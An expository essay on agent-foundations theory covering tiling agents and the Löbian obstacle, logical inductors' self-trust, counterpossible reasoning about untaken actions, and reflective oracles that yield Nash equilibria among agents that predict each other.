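Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in their 2013 work on "tiling" agents, which approve successors of their own kind, much as identical tiles fit together. An agent could avoid the obstacle by working through its successor's search itself, but then it would have little reason to build the successor. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares use the term "Vingean reflection" for the harder task of trusting a successor whose specific decisions the agent cannot foresee.

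Starting with a stronger theory postpones the problem. Let T₁ be T plus the assumption that T's proofs about safety are correct, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. A program that reasons in T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₉₉, which can approve one that reasons in T₉₈. After a hundred handovers, the program reasons in T and cannot approve a successor.

Probabilities allow a handover without this loss. Suppose both programs raise the gate to a certain height only if their credence that it is safe is above 0.99, and their credences satisfy the reflection principle of Christiano et al. The successor starts with the same credences as the first program, learns which of ten weather reports is correct, and conditions on it. By the reflection principle, the first program is certain, to within any margin, of its own credence in each report and in each combination of a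 report with safety. It is therefore certain what the successor's credence in safety will be after each report. Suppose that credence is above 0.99 after four of the reports and below 0.99 after the other six. Conditional on the successor raising the gate, the first program's credence in safety is an average of the four higher credences, so it is also above 0.99. The first program can therefore approve the successor, which can approve a third program in the same way.

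However, this successor only learns about the weather. It can't improve at mathematics, because a coherent reasoner is already certain of every theorem, yet the usual reason to want a successor is that it will think for longer. The argument also covers only one decision at a time. A program that hands over for good has to approve an unlimited number of later decisions. The obvious way is to rely on the general statement that its credences are coherent and obey the principle, but a reflective reasoner gives that statement probability 0. There is still no computable version of the reasoner, so the example falls short of the worked case that Yudkowsky asked for in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*.

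Theorem 4.12.4, the self-trust theorem for logical inductors, covers a successor that has thought for longer. Suppose that on day n an inductor considers leaving the nth gate to its later self, which will raise the gate if its credence in a safety sentence φ_n on day f(n) is above 0.99. We use a continuous threshold indicator that rises from 0 at a credence of 0.985 to 1 at 0.99. If the inductor's expected value for this indicator is 0.4, the theorem implies that its expected value for the indicator multiplied by φ_n's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false) is at least about 0.985 × 0.4 = 0.394. The inductor therefore assigns a probability of at most about 0.006 to the later self raising the gate and φ_n being false. The theorem also applies to day f(f(n)) and later days, so the guarantee does not weaken from one handover to the next.

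Inductors can also learn to trust a successor that relies on proofs, even proofs from a stronger theory. An inductor learns to expect that no proof of computably bounded length will derive a contradiction from its own Γ. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the same holds for every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list. An inductor for Peano arithmetic learns to trust ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, in this way if ZFC is consistent. Given an efficiently computable list of inconsistent theories, an inductor also learns to disbelieve the nth theory by day n, even if the shortest contradictions are very long.

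So an inductor can become nearly certain that a successor with a limited search will never find a proof that ten metres is safe. Consistency is enough here because T proves that ten metres is not safe. But a consistent theory can still prove some false claims. For example, Peano arithmetic plus the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" is consistent but proves a falsehood.

Both kinds of trust hold only eventually, and small errors can add up over many handovers. For example, an error of 1/n at the nth gate tends to zero as n grows, but over a million gates these errors would allow about 14 more floods than the thresholds imply.

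A more serious problem is that the natural wording of φ_n, "if the gate goes up, there is no flood", can make it a probabilistic liar sentence. In classical logic, this conditional is true whenever the gate stays down. So if raising the gate always causes a flood, φ_n is true if and only if the gate stays down, which happens if and only if the later credence in φ_n is at most 0.99.

Its price therefore settles very close to 0.99, and the proportion of gates that stay down keeps returning to 99%. The rest go up, and each one causes a flood. The self-trust theorem still holds. It limits the probability that the gate goes up and causes a flood to about 1.5%, but it doesn't show that raising the gate is safe.

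Trusting an agent's later beliefs is therefore not enough to trust its later decisions. Demski and colleagues' 2025 work on tiling starts from decisions instead, but much of what it still needs is a sound way to determine what would happen if the agent took a given action.

### The value of an action the agent won't take

A common way to value an action is by its expected payoff given that the agent performs it. This uses conditional probabilities such as P(flood and raise) divided by P(raise). An agent that predicts itself well is nearly certain not to take the actions it rejects, so for those actions it divides by a number at or near zero.

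A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* showed how this can mislead a reasoner that satisfies the reflection principle. Let G be the probabilistic liar with threshold 0.1. The agent has two options:

- A pays $10 if G is false and nothing if G is true;
- B pays $5.

The principle gives G a credence of 0.1, so A appears to be worth $9. But there seem to be coherent credences that satisfy the principle, give A probability 0 and B probability 1, and lead the agent to choose B. The agent cannot divide by its actual credence in A, but it can reason about the symbol P. It is certain only that P(A) is smaller than every ordinary positive number, so it may believe that P(A) is a positive infinitesimal. The ratio of two infinitesimals can be anything, so the agent can be certain that the probability of G given A is more than 0.5. A then seems to be worth less than $5, so the agent takes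 B, as it predicted.

Another commenter had run into similar cases and concluded that the principle is too weak, because it need not hold when we suppose that the agent takes A. Strengthening the principle to hold under that supposition leads to a contradiction. The agent would then have an accurate model of itself in which A is not the best choice, so it would not take A.

One could require the agent to take any action to which it gives probability 0, a rule the commenter called playing chicken. This makes it coherent to imagine the agent taking A. But in the imagined situation, the agent takes A while giving A probability 0, so it gives probability 0 to the situation it is in.

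A logical inductor faces the same question in another form. If an agent is a deterministic program, Γ proves which action it takes, and each alternative contradicts Γ. Questions about such alternatives are called counterpossible. Garrabrant and colleagues compare them to asking what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. In 1993 a mathematician could sensibly reply that non-modular elliptic curves would exist. Once the theorem was proved, any answer was logically valid. Garrabrant and colleagues include reasonable answers to counterpossible questions in their list of desiderata, as number 16. They think an inductor's answers are likely to be reasonable while a proof is still a long way off, but they have no theorem showing this.

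Such a theorem is hard to get because an agent that avoids an action because of a mistaken belief can keep traders from earning enough to correct that belief. Suppose G would be true on only 10% of the days on which the agent took A, but the inductor prices A at 0.0001 and "A and G" at 0.00006. Its probability for G given A is then 0.6. A trader who notices the error can sell "A and G", but earns at most 0.006 cents a share. If the error leads the agent to keep avoiding A, both prices keep falling, and so do the trader's possible profits. The total profit can stay finite while the ratio of the prices stays at 0.6 forever.

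Experiments would correct this error. If the agent took A at random on 1% of days, "A and G" would cost 0.6 cents but be worth only 0.1 cents on average, and a trader could make half a cent a day by selling it until the price fell. This policy is sensible when the stakes are small, but poor for an agent managing a reservoir, which would sometimes have to flood the valley to stay well informed. Experiments can also give the wrong answer, because an action taken at random may have different consequences from the same action taken deliberately, particularly when other agents are trying to predict the choice.

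The agent also has to decide how long to think before it acts. Suppose it can take $5, or a bet that pays $10 if φ is true, and its credence in φ is 0.4. The bet is worth $4, so it should take the $5 if it must choose now. If more thought would settle φ, it could take the bet when φ is true and the $5 otherwise, for an average of

0.4 × $10 + 0.6 × $5 = $7.

Thinking would then be worth $2. It would be worth nothing if it would leave the credence at 0.4. In both cases the expected later credence is 0.4, so the theorem that an inductor expects no net change in its credences does not distinguish them.

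An inductor can estimate the difference, because Γ determines the payoff from choosing well later, and the inductor can therefore assign that payoff an expected value today. But it can't act on the estimate by concentrating on φ. Garrabrant and colleagues list this ability to direct reasoning as Desideratum 15 and trace it to Leonard Savage's 1967 call for a probability theory that accounts for the effort of thinking. The exact models don't address the question, since a coherent reasoner has no mathematics left to do.

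### Oracles for players who predict each other

Two programs cannot predict each other by simulation, because if each runs the other, neither run ever ends. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) points out that a halting oracle lets a program predict ordinary programs, but not other programs that use the oracle. The paper defines an oracle that can answer questions about the programs that use it.

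A query to this oracle, O, is a pair (M, p). M is a program that may toss coins and consult O, and that returns 0 or 1 with probability 1. The number p is a fraction between 0 and 1. O is *reflective* if, for every query,

- O(M, p) = 1 whenever M returns 1 with probability greater than p;
- O(M, p) = 0 whenever M returns 1 with probability less than p.

If the probability is exactly p, O may answer at random with any odds, and every answer is independent of the others.

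O's random answers prevent a contradiction. Suppose M queries O about whether M returns 1 with probability above 0.8, then returns the opposite of the answer, 1 − O(M, 0.8). Write q for the probability that O answers 1, so that M returns 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were above 0.8, O would always answer 1, and M would never return 1. If 1 − q were below 0.8, O would always answer 0, and M would always return 1. Both cases are contradictory, so 1 − q is exactly 0.8, and O answers 1 with probability 0.2. This randomness replaces the infinitesimals in the 2013 model, where the reasoner is unsure whether its credence in the liar is infinitesimally below 0.8.

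Fallenstein and colleagues use the oracle to build an agent that chooses between two actions, 0 and 1. The agent receives utilities between 0 and 1 and a program that gives the outcome of each action. This program may contain other agents. A second program, E, subtracts the utility of action 0 from the utility of action 1, adds 1, halves the result, and returns 1 with that probability. E therefore returns 1 with probability above 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent calls O(E, 1/2) and takes the action the oracle returns.

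In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins a dollar if the choices match, and player 2 wins it if they differ. Let heads be action 1, and let s₁ and s₂ be the probabilities that the players choose it. For player 1, heads wins with probability s₂ and tails with probability 1 − s₂, so E returns 1 with probability

(s₂ − (1 − s₂) + 1)/2 = s₂.

Player 1 is in effect asking whether s₂ is above 1/2. The same calculation for player 2 gives 1 − s₁.

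If s₂ were above 1/2, player 1 would always choose heads. Then 1 − s₁ would be 0, so player 2 would always choose tails and s₂ would be 0. If s₂ were below 1/2, player 1 would always choose tails, player 2 would always choose heads, and s₂ would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so s₂ must be 1/2. If s₁ were anything other than 1/2, player 2 would have a definite best reply and s₂ would be 0 or 1, so s₁ must be 1/2 too. Each player asks the oracle only which action is better, and the oracle's coin tosses make the choices unpredictable without either player deciding to randomise.

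This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Theorem 4.1 of Fallenstein and colleagues extends the result to any number of players with two actions each. It shows that the agents' strategies form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on the queries they make, and that every equilibrium comes from some reflective oracle. For example, if two drivers want to keep to the same side of the road, both go left under one reflective oracle and both go right under another, so agents who share an oracle share a convention as well as an ability to predict.

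The construction also works in reverse. Given a finite set of n queries whose programs make at most B calls each and ask only about queries in the set, Fallenstein and colleagues construct a game with n × (2B + 1) players whose equilibria give the oracle's answers. The liar program above needs three players. The first chooses between a fixed payoff of 0.8 and a payoff equal to the program's chance of returning 1. The second must copy the first player's probabilities, and the third plays a version of matching pennies that lowers the second's payoff for inaccurate copying. Any algorithm that finds Nash equilibria can therefore answer a small, closed set of queries.

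The agent gets the value of an untaken action from a program it is given, not from the oracle. The program specifies what each action leads to, so the agent never has to condition on doing something it won't do. A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* had proposed the same step in 2013, with the payoff as a given function of the action, and had sketched how Nash equilibria would follow from the reflection principle. Taking the payoffs as given is harmless in matching pennies, where the rules specify them, but it skips the difficult part for an agent that has to work out for itself what its actions would lead to.

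### What a logical inductor offers the same players

Equilibrium results use an exact fixed point because a small error in prediction can produce a large change in the best reply. If player 1 thinks that player 2 will choose heads with probability 0.5001, player 1's best reply is to choose heads every time, and player 2's best reply to that is to choose tails every time.

Garrabrant and colleagues expect that logical inductors can already replace logically omniscient reasoners in game theory and economics. We can test this by letting two players use the same inductor. On day n, player 1 chooses heads if the inductor's credence that player 2 will choose heads is above 1/2. Player 2 chooses heads if the inductor's credence that player 1 will choose heads is below 1/2. Suppose the credence that player 2 will choose heads kept returning to 0.6. Player 1 would choose heads on those days, and the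 inductor would learn to predict this with near certainty. Player 2 would therefore choose tails. The inductor would learn that too, so its credence that player 2 will choose heads would fall towards 0 instead of staying at 0.6. A similar argument rules out credences that keep returning to values below 1/2, and both credences tend to 1/2.

So the players' beliefs approach the equilibrium without an oracle, using an algorithm that a computer could run in principle, but their behavior may not. Both choices depend only on which side of 1/2 each price falls on, and the argument does not show that the choices match half the time, as they do in equilibrium. An outsider who calculated the prices before moving could also beat either player every day. Someone with access to the reflective oracle has no such advantage, because the oracle tosses a new coin each time it is asked a player's question.

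### Learning who the other players are

The players in *Reflective Oracles* know the game and one another's programs from the start. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who have to learn each other's strategies. They showed that Bayesian players learn to predict one another if each gives positive probability to what the others actually do, a condition known as a grain of truth. This condition is hard to satisfy for a wide class of strategies, because a player's best reply to its beliefs about the class often lies outside the class.

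Reflective oracles solve this problem because a program with access to the oracle can play a best reply to beliefs about the strategies of other such programs. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* proves that when Bayesian players with such beliefs know the repeated game they are playing, their play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium. In repeated matching pennies, players who care mostly about the present round eventually choose heads about half the time.

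A 2001 result by Dean Foster and Peyton Young seems to rule this out. They add a small random amount to each payoff, so two actions almost never have exactly the same value and rational players almost never randomise. Players who don't randomise either fail to predict each other or pass up a chance to win. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* answers that its payoffs cannot vary by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle can make the values exactly equal. The oracle can do this because some programs in the players' beliefs never halt, and it may choose what to predict for them. The equilibrium depends on the values being exactly equal, so a slightly inaccurate oracle would break it.

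The results also require every player to use the same oracle. The paper concedes that this critical assumption is sensible for one agent that predicts itself but hard to justify for separate agents, though it suggests that members of a common culture might come close to meeting it. Like a logical inductor's guarantees, the guarantee of approximate equilibrium holds only in the long run, and a program can compute the strategies only in the limit. On a problem that involves learning, the exact approach therefore loses much of its advantage at finite times.

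*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) takes the self-model further with agents that consider hypotheses about whole "universes" that include the agent, so they predict their own actions along with everything else. One version uses a new device, the reflective universal inductor, which is an exact fixed point and not a logical inductor, despite its name. The device returns answers to queries about a weighted average of programs' predictions. The average includes all programs that can query the same device, with a limit on the number of queries each can make, and gives simpler programs more weight.

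Programs that stop producing output add nothing to this average, whereas a reflective oracle can assign their missing probability arbitrarily. However, all the agents must start from the same prior and can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. Reflective oracles allow different priors and unlimited planning, and Meulemans and colleagues leave combining the advantages of the two approaches to later work.

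These agents also decide differently when they play a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of themselves. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. The agents of Fallenstein and colleagues compare their actions while holding the copy's action fixed. Defecting then earns 1 more whatever the copy does, so both defect. The agents of Meulemans and colleagues treat their own choice as evidence about the copy's. They expect 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so both cooperate. An exact fixed point makes the agents' predictions consistent, but the designer still has to choose how the agents use those predictions.

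Treating choices as evidence means using conditional probabilities again. In this framework they are always defined, because every finite history has some program that prints it and therefore has positive probability. But the proof that the predictions become accurate covers only the history that actually occurs. Meulemans and colleagues therefore prove convergence to a *subjective* equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly the best one according to its own beliefs. An agent that wrongly believes an action is bad may never take it, and so may never correct that belief.

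*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* uses Thompson sampling to deal with untried actions when the players don't know the game. The agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its current credences, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again. It will sometimes try an action that it thinks is probably bad, because a hypothesis it has not ruled out recommends it. With these strategies, the probability that each player is close to a best reply tends to 1 in every computable game, even if the players don't know at first that anyone else is playing. Random experiments would correct a logical inductor in the same way, and they have the same drawback when a single mistake is a disaster.
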